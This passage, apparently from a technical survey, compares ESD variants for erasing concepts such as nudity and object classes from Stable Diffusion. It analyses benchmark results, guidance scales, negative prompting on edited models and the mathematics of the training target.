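| Cassette player | 15.6 → 0.6 | 20.6 |
| English springer | 92.5 → 6.2 | 14.0 |
| Gas pump | 75.4 → 8.6 | 12.0 |
| Tench | 78.4 → 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Chain saw | 66.0 → 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Parachute | 98.0 → 23.8 | 10.6 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 → 5.8 | 10.5 |
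| Church | 73.8 → 54.2 | 7.1 |
| Average | 78.2 → 12.6 | 15.0 |

The average for erased classes is a good result, but the other classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%, which is a large drop for removing one object. The drop also varies a lot with the class erased. Erasing French horns worked almost perfectly but lowered the other classes by 26 points, while erasing churches mostly failed and lowered them by only 7. Visual similarity can't fully explain the drop, since French horns don't look much like fish, dogs or petrol pumps.

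Churches and parachutes were the two worst failures. The edited models removed crosses from churches and ribs from parachutes, but the classifier often still recognised the building or canopy that remained. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), a later paper led by Gandikota, also names the partial removal of objects such as churches as a limitation of ESD-u. A plausible cause is that once a latent has started to turn into a large stone building, the word "church" adds little to the teacher's δ except the details that set a church apart from other such buildings. Subtracting δ would then remove those details and leave the building. Nobody seems to have tested this by checking whether δ shrinks to the cross and steeple late in generation.

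The Imagenette experiment has no ESD-x models for comparison. The MACE team supplied that comparison on CIFAR-10, another set of ten everyday classes, including airplanes, cars, birds and cats. They trained ten models with each variant and generated 200 images for every class and for three synonyms of the erased class. CLIP served as the classifier. Averaged over the ten models:

- The unedited model produced a recognisable example of the requested class 99% of the time, and 84% of the time when the prompt used a synonym.
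- ESD-x reduced the erased class to 27% and its synonyms to 32%. The other nine classes stayed at 97%.
- ESD-u reduced the erased class to 18% and its synonyms to 16%, but the other classes fell to 87%.

This is the clearest evidence of how the variants differ, because one team trained both on the same model and tested them the same way. ESD-u suppressed the synonyms as thoroughly as the name itself but did more damage to other classes. ESD-x left the other classes almost intact but suppressed the synonyms less thoroughly. Results for single classes are more erratic. Both variants left cats in about 12% of images, but ESD-x left cars in 60% and ESD-u left them in 30%.

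### Two opposite results on nudity

I2P prompts rarely name nudity, so they should favour ESD-u, and they did in Gandikota and colleagues' tests. ESD-u at η = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. To compare the layers directly, the researchers set η to 3 in both variants and measured the share of unsafe images. For I2P's "sexual" prompts, that share fell from 0.35 to 0.12 with ESD-u and to 0.23 with ESD-x. ESD-u also did better in the six other categories, including violence and self-harm, although both models were trained to erase only "nudity".

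Kim and colleagues found the reverse. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with prompts of the form "[country] body". The unedited model produced nude images 74.18% of the time, ESD-u at η = 3 did so 43.30% of the time, and ESD-x at η = 3 only 14.32%. They concluded that ESD-x was much better at removing nudity and used it for the rest of their comparisons. (Their own method, SDD, also trains the cross-attention layers.)

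The MACE team also ran both variants on I2P, and so did *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024). The table shows all four comparisons.

| Study | Prompts | What counts | Unedited | ESD-u | ESD-x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | I2P, "sexual" | images flagged by NudeNet or Q16 | 35% | 12% | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues | "[country] body" | images with a NudeNet unsafe score above 0.7 | 74.18% | 43.30% | 14.32% |
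| *MACE* | all of I2P | body parts found by NudeNet, threshold 0.6 | 743 | 123 | 315 |
| *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* | all of I2P | images with an exposed part, NudeNet threshold 0.7 | 5.46% | 0.74% | 2.17% |

Neither the negative guidance scale nor the choice of erased word can be responsible, because Gandikota and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both compared the variants at η = 3 and erased the single word "nudity". Too little training is also an unlikely cause. Kim and colleagues plotted the share of unsafe images during an ESD run, and it barely changed between 500 and 2,000 steps. Sampling error is negligible, since the standard error with 5,000 images is below one percentage point.

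The detection threshold doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. The fourth study tried 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and ESD-u did better at every threshold. The ESD-x model exposed body parts about twice as often as the ESD-u model at 0.3, and about three times as often at 0.8. Kim and colleagues also used 0.7, but that score may not mean the same thing in both studies, because NudeNet contains more than one tool. Kim and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the whole image an unsafe score, while the fourth study used a detector that gives a confidence for each body part.

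False alarms could therefore still affect the percentages. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images in which a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy. The flagged images included covered people, male torsos, armour and puppets. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce such false alarms. Prompts that end in "body" will often produce a torso, clothed or not, so false alarms should be more common with them than with I2P prompts. But they could reverse the ranking only if they were far more common for ESD-u than for ESD-x. That could happen if the ESD-u model still drew people, but clothed, while the ESD-x model stopped drawing people. The published percentages aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

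The prompts are the more likely explanation. "Japan body" is an easy case for a method that edits how the network responds to words, because "body" is close to "nudity", the word used in training. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* lists the 50 words, from a vocabulary of 3,000 common English words, whose CLIP embeddings are most similar to that of "nudity". The list includes "body", "naked", "breast" and "skin", but also "and", "second" and "oh", so similarity in this space isn't purely a matter of meaning. ESD-x should therefore change what "body" contributes to the image. Many I2P prompts contain no such word, and the nudity comes from some combination of an artist's name, a pose and a setting, which leaves ESD-x less to change.

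This explains ESD-x's good result on the body prompts better than it explains ESD-u's poor one. ESD-u may do poorly because it leaves cross-attention intact, so "body" still sends its usual signal into the network, and guidance amplifies the difference between that signal and the empty prompt's. If the conditional and unconditional predictions have shifted in the same way, much of the edit cancels out of that difference. A mild push away from nudity may be enough for an I2P prompt that only sometimes produces nudity, but too weak for a prompt that produces it three times out of four.

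Kim and colleagues give a single figure for each variant and don't mention repeated training runs, so their ESD-u model may also have been unusually poor. Running both models on both sets of prompts and scoring all the images with the same detector could narrow down the explanation. Until then, the I2P results are the better guide to how an edited Stable Diffusion model handles prompts that don't name the concept, because three teams agree on them. The results on the body prompts are a reason not to rely on ESD-u for short, suggestive prompts.

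ESD-u does better than ESD-x on I2P but slightly worse on ordinary prompts. After nudity erasure, the MACE paper reports an FID on everyday captions of 14.4 for ESD-x and 15.1 for ESD-u, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model. The CLIP score was also slightly lower for ESD-u.

### Later use of the two variants

Recent papers add less new evidence than they appear to, because some of their ESD results match figures published earlier. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) follows Gandikota and colleagues in training only the layers outside cross-attention when the concept is nudity. It lists ESD exposure rates of 5.32%, 2.36%, 0.74% and 0.23% at the four NudeNet thresholds. These are identical to the ESD-u figures in the 2024 paper on adversarial preservation, so they don't count as a second measurement. Likewise, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier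 for Concept Erasing* reports a total of 315 detected body parts for ESD-x on I2P, the same total as in MACE.

That table also omits ESD-u, which scored 123 in the MACE comparison. A reader would conclude that ESD leaves more than twice as much nudity as its recommended variant actually does. When a paper reports a result for "ESD", the choice of variant can matter as much as the difference between ESD and the paper's proposed method.

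*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted both variants to Infinity-2B, which predicts an image as a series of increasingly fine grids instead of using diffusion, and the ranking reversed. On I2P's 931 "sexual" prompts, NudeNet found 1,042 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 296 after ESD-x and 466 after ESD-u. For Pikachu and SpongeBob, ESD-u removed the named character slightly better and kept other characters closer to their prompts. ESD-x had the better FID on everyday captions, at 6.4 against 8.8. Infinity also uses a summary of the prompt as its first token, so text reaches the other layers without passing through cross-attention. This makes the division between the variants less clear, but it doesn't explain the reversal. The advice for Stable Diffusion may therefore not hold for other kinds of generator.

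Other methods change different parts of the network. *All but One* (2023) argues that erasure trains on so few examples that the model easily overfits. Its method trains only the final linear layer of each cross-attention and self-attention block, leaving the weights that compute the attention maps unchanged. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* instead changes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, using a formula rather than gradient training. It removed individual kinds of nudity about as well as ESD-x, with less effect on other concepts.

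## Choosing the guidance scales

Anyone who trains an ESD model must also choose how strong to make the edit. Three numbers affect this, and papers and code often call each of them just "guidance".

- The negative guidance scale η is part of the training target, ε\*(∅) − ηδ. It sets how far the target lies beyond the unconditional prediction.
- The training-latent scale applies while the edited model makes the latents for training. It influences which latents training uses, but it doesn't appear in the target.
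- The generation guidance scale α applies when somebody makes an image with the finished model.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* gives all three scales for its ESD-x baseline: η = 1, a training-latent scale of 3 and α = 7.5. The *ESD* documentation page for eval-learn, a toolkit for testing erasure methods, lists defaults of η = 2 and α = 7.5 and has no separate setting for the training latents. Someone who runs the toolkit unchanged therefore tests a model with a more distant target than the usual ESD model.

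The same value also has different effects on different scales. Setting α = 1 effectively turns guidance off, whereas η = 1 already reverses the concept direction in full. The DDIM sampler, which makes the latents, has its own parameter called η, which controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. ESD's training code sets this η to zero.

The training-latent scale is a compromise. At the start of training, the edited model is a copy of the original, so a scale of 3 steers its latents toward the concept by 3δ. A user who generates at α = 7.5 steers by 7.5δ and passes through latents that show the concept more strongly. Training at 7.5 would match that use more closely, but strong guidance makes images more alike. An ESD run has only 1,000 latents to learn from, so a lower scale probably helps by keeping them varied.

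### What happened when η increased

Gandikota and colleagues trained three ESD-u models to erase "nudity", with η set to 1, 3 and 10. To measure interference, they generated 1,000 images for each of the ten Imagenette classes with each model, then used a classifier to assign each image one of 1,000 labels. The table also includes the FID on everyday captions that they reported for two of the three models.

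| η | Nudity cases removed | Loss of object accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 14.50 |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | – |

The first percentage is the drop from 796 to 134 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts. If the other two percentages have the same baseline, about 96 such images remained at η = 3 and about 64 at η = 10. Raising η from 1 to 3 then removed roughly 40 more of these images, out of 4,703 generated, and doubled the damage to objects. Raising it from 3 to 10 removed about 30 more and increased the damage to nearly five times its level at η = 1.

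The choice of concept matters about as much as the choice of η. In the Imagenette experiment, erasing a single object class at η = 1 lowered the other classes' scores by 15 points on average, about as much as erasing nudity did at η = 3. A value that is safe for one concept may be too high for another. The ablation covers only ESD-u, so it doesn't show how quickly interference grows with η when training changes the cross-attention layers.

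Gandikota and colleagues caution against reading the mild edit's lower FID (13.68, compared with 14.50 for the unedited model) as an improvement in image quality. The reference photographs come from COCO, a curated collection without nudity, so a model that has stopped producing nudity may generate images closer to that collection even if they are no better. In the MACE team's comparison, by contrast, ESD-u had a slightly higher FID than the unedited model.

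The rise to 17.27 at η = 3 is harder to explain away, because that model produces even less nudity. CLIP scores, which measure how well the images match everyday captions, hardly changed. They were 0.1592 for the unedited model, 0.1585 at η = 1 and 0.1586 at η = 3, so they barely reflected the 14% loss on named objects.

ESD-u at η = 3 has a slightly worse FID than Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting according to the figures in Gandikota and colleagues' main table, but a better one according to their own measurements. The table gives Safe Latent Diffusion an FID of 16.90 at its medium setting and 18.76 at maximum, both copied from Schramowski and colleagues. Gandikota and colleagues report their own measurements, 18.71 and 25.29, in a footnote.

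### Effects on other kinds of unsafe image

I2P also covers six categories besides sexual content. The next table gives the share of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged in each category. Its last column is for a model trained to erase Safe Latent Diffusion's list of harms instead of the single word "nudity".

| I2P category | Unedited | "nudity", η = 1 | "nudity", η = 3 | "nudity", η = 10 | List of harms, η = 1 |
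|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A larger η lowered the share in every category, except for a small rise for harassment between η = 1 and η = 3. In the sexual category, the share of 0.08 at η = 10 is close to the classifiers' false-positive rate of about 9%, so this test could hardly detect any further improvement.

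The falls in the other categories are harder to interpret, because the flagged share doesn't separate safer images from damaged ones. The share of flagged images in the illegal-activity category halved by η = 10, even though the word "nudity" has little to do with illegal activity. Some of this fall may be real, since unsafe themes overlap in pictures and in captions. But the same model also lost a third of its accuracy on ordinary objects, and a classifier is less likely to flag a weapon or a wound that it can't recognise.

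Changing the text often works better for those categories than raising η. Training on the list of harms at η = 1 gave a lower flagged share than training on "nudity" at η = 3 in five of the seven categories. The exceptions were illegal activity and sexual content, where the single word is more direct. For shocking images, the list also did better than "nudity" at η = 10, with a flagged share of 0.16 compared with 0.27. Gandikota and colleagues don't report object accuracy for the model trained on the list, so we don't know how much accuracy it loses.

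Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting did better on this test than any of these ESD-u models. Its shares ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 and were lower than theirs in all seven categories.

### How η and α combine

The tests above used α = 7.5, which matters because the sampler multiplies whatever η put into the model. The following derivation assumes that training succeeded perfectly and left the unconditional prediction unchanged:

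ε_θ(c) = ε\*(∅) − ηδ and ε_θ(∅) = ε\*(∅)

Classifier-free guidance takes the difference between these two predictions, which is −ηδ, and multiplies it by α. The guided prediction for the concept's name is then

ε\*(∅) + α(−ηδ) = ε\*(∅) − αηδ

With η = 1 and α = 7.5, the edited model pushes 7.5δ away from the concept. The original model pulls 7.5δ toward it.

In the two-dimensional example, the teacher's unconditional prediction was (0.2, 0.5), its conditional prediction was (0.6, 0.1), and δ was (0.4, −0.4). Before editing, the guided prediction is

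(0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 × (0.4, −0.4) = (3.2, −2.5)

After editing at η = 1 it is

(0.2, 0.5) − 7.5 × (0.4, −0.4) = (−2.8, 3.5)

Only the product of the two scales matters here. A model trained at η = 3 and sampled at α = 2.5 gets the same push as one trained at η = 1 and sampled at α = 7.5. At α = 7.5, the push would be 22.5δ for η = 3 and 75δ for η = 10. Ordinary guidance rarely moves a prediction that far, so the sampler may reach latents unlike anything in the network's training, where its predictions are unreliable. An erasure test at α = 7.5 describes the model only at that setting, because lowering α weakens the push in proportion.

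### Why a larger η tolerates incomplete training

Training rarely reaches its target exactly. Suppose it covers a fraction r of the distance from the original conditional prediction to the target. That distance is (1 + η)δ, so the edited prediction is ε\*(∅) + (1 − r(1 + η))δ, and the guided one is

ε\*(∅) + α(1 − r(1 + η))δ

The table shows the resulting multiple of δ at α = 7.5. Positive numbers mean that guidance still steers toward the concept.

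| Fraction of the distance covered | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.75 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 90% | +0.75 | −6 | −19.5 |
| 100% | 0 | −7.5 | −22.5 |

At η = 0, training that falls short of its target leaves some pull toward the concept. At η = 1, training only needs to cover half the distance to the target to cancel that pull, and at η = 3 only a quarter. A positive η therefore gives a margin for error, even if the user would be satisfied with a neutral result.

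The margin matters most for prompts that don't contain the erased name, because they receive only part of the edit. These include most I2P prompts. If a prompt receives a third of the shift, it still leads toward nudity at η = 1 but leads away from it at η = 3. This may be why increasing η kept removing images in the ablation, although η = 1 should be more than enough for the word "nudity" itself.

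The same reasoning predicts interference. If a fraction f of the shift reaches an unrelated prompt and the unconditional prediction stays put, the guided prediction for that prompt moves by −αf(1 + η)δ. The unwanted change should grow in proportion to 1 + η, which is 2, 4 and 11 for the three models. The measured losses in object accuracy were 7%, 14% and 34%, or about 3.5, 3.5 and 3.1 per unit of 1 + η. This agreement is surprisingly close for such a simple model, but it could be a coincidence, because it rests on three rounded numbers and accuracy need not fall in proportion to a shift in the predictions.

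### Limits of the derivation

The weakest assumption is that the unconditional prediction stays unchanged, since guidance at α = 7.5 magnifies any drift in it 6.5 times. *All but One* argues that such drift should be expected because the same weights produce the conditional and unconditional predictions, and that it can act like an unplanned concept in the guidance. Its method penalizes the squared difference between the edited and original models' unconditional predictions, and stops the concept loss from changing the unconditional prediction directly. ESD has neither safeguard, so αηδ is the intended push rather than a measured one.

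The derivation also covers only one step at one latent. The teacher's δ depends on the latent, and the edited and original models have different latents after the first step. A push of 7.5δ at each of 50 steps therefore doesn't add up to 50 times the same push.

The scale can also vary by prompt. *UnGuide* (2025) combines the guided predictions of the original and edited models with a weight that it chooses for each prompt. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) also uses η to set the strength of the erasure, but in models that build an image token by token instead of by diffusion. Some fast generators have no separate α because their training built guidance into the weights. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) shows that this rotates and lengthens δ itself.

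### Negative prompts on an edited model

A company that runs an edited model on its own servers could add a negative prompt as a second safeguard. The derivation predicts that this will backfire with an ESD model if the negative prompt is the erased name.

Let p be the user's prompt, π = ε(p) − ε(∅) its direction and c the unwanted name. On the original model, the usual negative-prompt formula gives

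ε(c) + α(ε(p) − ε(c)) = ε(∅) + απ − (α − 1)δ

so the name contributes a push of 6.5δ away from the concept at α = 7.5. In a perfectly trained ESD model, the name's direction is −ηδ instead of δ. Assuming that the edit has left the predictions for p and the empty prompt alone, the result becomes

ε(∅) + απ + (α − 1)ηδ

At η = 1, the negative prompt now pulls the image 6.5δ toward the concept. In the two-dimensional example with an empty user prompt, the original model predicts (−2.4, 3.1) and the edited model predicts (2.8, −2.1), which is close to the (3.2, −2.5) that the original model predicts when prompted for the concept. At η = 0, the concept's name no longer shifts the prediction, so the negative prompt has no effect.

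If the user's prompt is the erased name itself, ε(p) and ε(c) are equal, so the formula returns ε(c), which is only ηδ away from the unconditional prediction. The negative prompt has reduced the shift from 7.5δ to δ.

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, call this loss of the difference "guidance collapse" and study it as a way to get around negative prompts. At every time step, predictions for adversarial prompts, which elicit a concept without naming it, were closer to the negative prompt's prediction than those for harmless prompts were. When a prompt's prediction matches the negative prompt's in an unedited model, the usual formula returns the prediction for the unwanted concept.

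Their remedy starts from the unconditional prediction instead, using ε(∅) + α(ε(p) − ε(c)). If the difference is zero, the sampler uses the unconditional prediction. This helps an unedited model, but it doesn't correct the reversed sign in an ESD model. For a prompt that the edit didn't affect, the formula gives ε(∅) + απ + αηδ. At α = 7.5 and η = 1, the last term moves the prediction 7.5δ toward the concept.

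### Measurements of the combination

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested how edited models respond to safety guidance. Their models came from DUO, not ESD. DUO fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of unsafe and safe images. A parameter β controls how closely the edited model stays to the original, so a smaller β gives a stronger edit.

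They added either Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at its medium setting or SAFREE, which adjusts the parts of a prompt whose embeddings are close to those of unsafe terms. They tested nudity with 95 adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell collection and violence with 150 I2P prompts that very often lead to inappropriate images. They checked the nudity images with NudeNet and the violence images with Q16. The table gives the percentage of images that the detector classified as safe.

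| Task | β | Edited model alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD and learned embedding | With SAFREE and learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 90 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 99 |
| Nudity | 500 | 93 | 94 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| Nudity | 1000 | 72 | 72 | 68 | 99 | 96 |
| Nudity | 2000 | 44 | 48 | 57 | 94 | 95 |
| Violence | 250 | 61 | 56 | 54 | 62 | 74 |
| Violence | 500 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 81 | 93 |
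| Violence | 1000 | 61 | 76 | 79 | 88 | 95 |
| Violence | 2000 | 19 | 58 | 57 | 76 | 83 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety guidance brings marginal gains on violence and makes results worse on nudity. The table only partly supports this. On nudity, Safe Latent Diffusion never lowered the percentage and raised it by at most five points, while SAFREE lowered it for two of the four models. On violence, guidance greatly improved results for the two mildly edited models and slightly worsened them for the most strongly edited one. With only 95 prompts, a one-point difference is about one image.

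Their conclusion makes more sense when the change to the images is also considered. They measured similarity to the original model's images as one minus LPIPS. On nudity, the mildest edit with Safe Latent Diffusion produced 48% safe images at a similarity of 0.78, while the next stronger edit, without any guidance, produced 72% at 0.77. Strengthening the edit therefore produced many more safe images for about the same loss of similarity. On violence the two approaches were about equal, with 58% at 0.83 for the first and 61% at 0.82 for the second.

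Shin and colleagues' explanation is that an edited model no longer responds to explicit unsafe terms, so guidance based on those terms has little to subtract. The large gains on violence fit this, because a mildly edited model should still respond to words such as "bleeding". The small gain for the mildest nudity edit fits less well. Adversarial prompts may be part of the reason, since the researchers used them only for nudity. They give no results for safety guidance on the unedited model, which would show how well the guidance handles those prompts.

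To fix this, they replace the words with a text embedding that still evokes the concept. They freeze the edited model and use a collection of unsafe images to find an embedding from which the model can reproduce such images. The learned embedding's direction points toward the concept, so subtracting it steers generation away from the concept again. This raised the share of safe images for every model and both tasks (last two columns of the table).

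Using the learned embedding in Safe Latent Diffusion brings this improvement but lowers similarity, from 0.77 to 0.63 for the nudity model with β = 1000. In one case, adding it to a mild edit did barely better than a stronger edit alone. The mildest nudity edit with this addition reached 94% at a similarity of 0.71, and DUO alone with β = 500 reached 93% at 0.70. The benefit is clearer for violence, where the combination at β = 1000 reached 88% at 0.69, compared with 75% at 0.63 for DUO alone at β = 500.

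The method also needs unsafe images and, in principle, a new embedding for each edited model. But an embedding learned from the nudity model with β = 500 transferred to the other three models, and Safe Latent Diffusion then produced between 91% and 100% safe images. The case for replacing the erased name with a learned embedding should be stronger for ESD, because training with a positive η makes the name point away from the concept, whereas DUO has no such target. Comparing an ESD model's images with and without the erased name as a negative prompt would test this.

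## What distribution the training target describes

ESD's loss trains the model to match a target noise prediction, which was derived from the image distribution p(x)/p(c|x)^η. Even a model that matched this target exactly would not sample from that distribution. The distribution may not exist at commonly used values of η, and where it does, a sampler that combines noise predictions at each step draws from a different distribution.

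### Rewarding images for being unlike the concept

Dividing by p(c|x)^η makes images of the concept rarer, as intended. It also makes other images more common the less they resemble the concept, and nothing in the formula limits this. Suppose the original model gives two landscapes, neither containing a parachute, probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ for the label "parachute". Removing parachutes is no reason to make either landscape more common than the other, but the target raises the second's probability relative to the first's by a factor of 1,000 at η = 1 and a billion at η = 3.

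Koulischer and colleagues point out that the density may then have no finite total, although the ESD derivation assumes that it has one. A good classifier should give zero probability that the concept is present in images that plainly lack it, so the formula divides by zero for those images. Even if p(c|x) never reaches zero, the total can be infinite when p(c|x)^η shrinks faster than p(x) toward the edges of the distribution.

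### A one-dimensional example

In a one-dimensional example, each "image" is a single number. All images follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and images of the concept follow N(1, 0.8). Concept images are a subset of all images, which limits how common they can be. If their share is π, then p(c|x) = π p(x|c)/p(x), which can't exceed 1 for any x. The ratio p(x|c)/p(x) peaks at x = 5 with a value of about 13.6, so π can be at most 1/13.6, or about 7%.

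By Bayes' rule the ESD target is proportional to p(x)^(1+η)/p(x|c)^η. Its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

−(1 + η)x²/2 + η(x − 1)²/1.6 = −(1 − η/4)x²/2 − 1.25ηx + constant

For η below 4, this describes a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 − η/4) and mean −1.25η/(1 − η/4).

- At η = 1 the target is N(−1.67, 1.33). It lies on the far side of zero from the concept, but it still overlaps with the original images.
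- At η = 3 it is N(−15, 4). The original model would practically never produce an image near −15.
- At η = 10 the logarithm grows as 0.75x² in both directions, so the total is infinite and there is no distribution.

The general condition follows from the same algebra. If the concept has variance v and all images have variance 1, the x² term has the coefficient −(1 + η − η/v)/2. The target exists only if this is negative, which requires

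v > η/(1 + η)

The concept's variance must exceed 0.5 at η = 1, 0.75 at η = 3 and 0.91 at η = 10. It must also stay below 1, or p(c|x) would exceed 1 somewhere. A large η therefore works only for concepts that vary almost as much as images in general.

Guidance during generation raises the threshold further because it makes the effective scale αη. At the usual settings of η = 1 and α = 7.5, the threshold is 7.5/8.5, or 0.88, and the example concept's variance of 0.8 falls below it. No density therefore corresponds to these settings in this example, although the training target alone is well defined.

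With Gaussians in many dimensions, the condition must hold in every direction, so a single feature that varies very little within the concept is enough to violate it. Most concepts worth erasing probably have such features, since a painter's style or a parachute's shape varies much less within the concept than across images in general.

Unlike the example's x, real pixel values are bounded, and if p(c|x) also stays above some small positive value, the total is always finite. The target then concentrates on the images with the lowest p(c|x) instead of diverging. The example also makes the concept overlap heavily with everything else. At π = 0.07, an image at x = 1, the centre of the concept, has only a 13% probability of belonging to it, whereas a photograph of a parachute is rarely ambiguous. Koulischer and colleagues likewise warn against drawing strong conclusions from low-dimensional cases,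 because negative prompting uses the same formula and is useful in practice.

A trained network also doesn't match its target exactly, so a real ESD model may not behave as badly as the example suggests. The usual test of image quality, FID on everyday captions, can't show whether it does, because the target density describes only images generated from the erased name and FID is measured on images from other prompts.

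### Why combining predictions at each noise level gives something else

Even if the target density exists, a diffusion sampler needs the scores of noisy versions of it to draw samples. ESD instead combines the scores of the noisy original densities.

In the example, let η = 1 and let image and noise contribute equally to the variance (a_t² = σ_t² = 0.5). Adding noise to the target N(−1.67, 1.33) gives N(−1.18, 1.17). Adding noise to N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.8) before combining them gives N(−0.88, 1.13) instead. The sampler follows the second distribution, so its directions are slightly wrong at every step.

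Ordinary guidance has the same flaw. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) calculated its effect exactly for a case where all images follow N(0, 2) and images matching the prompt follow N(0, 1). At a guidance scale of 7.5, the density that guidance is supposed to sample from has a variance of 0.24. A sampler that adds noise at each step produces a variance of 0.14, and a deterministic one 0.011. The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance, so the guided result depends on the sampler as well as the formula.

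Their method also works for reversed guidance. If the scores are exact and a deterministic sampler takes very small steps, sampling amounts to solving a differential equation with a known solution. In the one-dimensional example, the samples have variance 1.25^s, where s is the total scale αη.

| Total scale αη | Target density | What the sampler produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(−1.67, 1.33) | N(−1.16, 1.25) |
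| 3 | N(−15, 4) | N(−4.05, 1.95) |
| 7.5 | none | N(−14.5, 5.33) |
| 10 | none | N(−23.7, 9.31) |

The sampler always returns a proper distribution, even when the target isn't one. When the target is proper, the samples stop short of it. This may partly explain why ESD works better than its target density would suggest. Strong settings still aren't safe, because at a total scale of 7.5 the samples centre on −14.5, while nearly all the original images lie between −3 and 3.

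Bradley and Nakkiran also show what guidance does instead of sampling from its supposed target. With the noisy sampler and very small steps, each guided step amounts to an ordinary denoising step followed by a correction, which is one step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics moves along the score of a density and adds noise, and it samples from that density if run for long enough. Applying the same algebra to reversed guidance gives an ordinary step with the empty prompt, followed by a correction toward p_t(x)/p_t(c|x)^(2η), where the subscript marks the noisy densities. This target has twice the nominal guidance strength, but the sampler takes only one small step toward it before the noise level changes.

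Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, traced failures in combining diffusion models to the same mismatch and concluded that the sampler, not the models, was responsible. Their remedy is to run several steps of Langevin dynamics or a related method at each noise level, so that the samples settle into the combined density before the noise decreases. The combined density at zero noise is the intended one, so the procedure ends by sampling from the intended distribution.

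This remedy could make the problem worse for ESD. If the combined density has no finite integral, the extra steps have no distribution to converge to, and the samples drift further from ordinary images the longer the steps run. In the example with a total scale of 7.5, the integral is finite only while the image contributes less than about 59% of the variance, so it is infinite during the last part of generation. Du and colleagues use a milder form of negation, which divides a wanted density by the unwanted one raised to the power 0.5.

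### What errors in the predictions add

The discussion so far has assumed exact scores. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) studies guidance toward one of two classes that occupy separate intervals. Every point in the wanted interval has p(c|x) = 1, so stronger guidance, which raises p(c|x) to a higher power, doesn't change the target density. Yet the paper proves that strong guidance concentrates the samples near the edge farthest from the other class. The samples move beyond the data before returning to that edge.

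The excursion matters because a network learns little about regions that its training data rarely reach. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed cases in which, under strong enough guidance, an arbitrarily small average score error in those regions keeps the samples from coming back. The samples end up outside the range of the data, where they would look like distorted images.

Their theorems concern guidance toward a class, but the danger should be at least as great for ESD, whose target moves predictions away from the concept without specifying what to move them toward. The frozen teacher also computes that target on latents from the edited model, and those latents may already have drifted to regions where the teacher's predictions are poor. Training on them would then copy the teacher's errors into the edited model's weights.

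In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in images generated from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stronger guidance produced latents with larger norms and more saturated colours. They attribute this to extrapolating along a straight line through two predictions. ESD at α = 7.5 extrapolates about as far in the opposite direction, but they didn't test reversed guidance.

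Ordinary guidance tends to miss its target in a way users like. For mixtures of Gaussians that meet certain conditions, *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance toward a class never lowers a classifier's confidence in that class, and that it makes the samples less varied. A user who asks for a parachute may well accept a set of very typical parachutes. Images from a model edited to erase parachutes have no comparable appeal, because the same prompt produces images that are unusually unlike parachutes.

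### A push that fades where the concept is absent

If the aim is to remove images of c and leave the rest alone, the natural target is

p(x)(1 − p(c|x))

This is, up to a constant, the density of images without the concept. The second factor is never greater than 1, so the total is always finite. That factor is nearly the same for an image with p(c|x) = 10⁻⁷ as for one with 10⁻⁴. In the one-dimensional example with π = 0.07, the target has a mean of −0.08 and a variance of 0.93, which is close to the original N(0, 1), as it should be when the concept makes up only 7% of images. SDD's target (η = 0) is p(x) itself, so its total is also finite, but it still contains the concept at its usual rate.

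Koulischer and colleagues derived a sampling method from this target and called it Dynamic Negative Guidance. Write q for p(c|x). By the chain rule,

∇ log(1 − q) = −∇q/(1 − q) = −[q/(1 − q)] ∇ log q

The gradient of log q is the quantity that the concept direction δ estimates, up to a factor of −1/σ_t. In terms of noise predictions, the method therefore follows

ε(∅) − λδ, with λ = λ₀ q/(1 − q)

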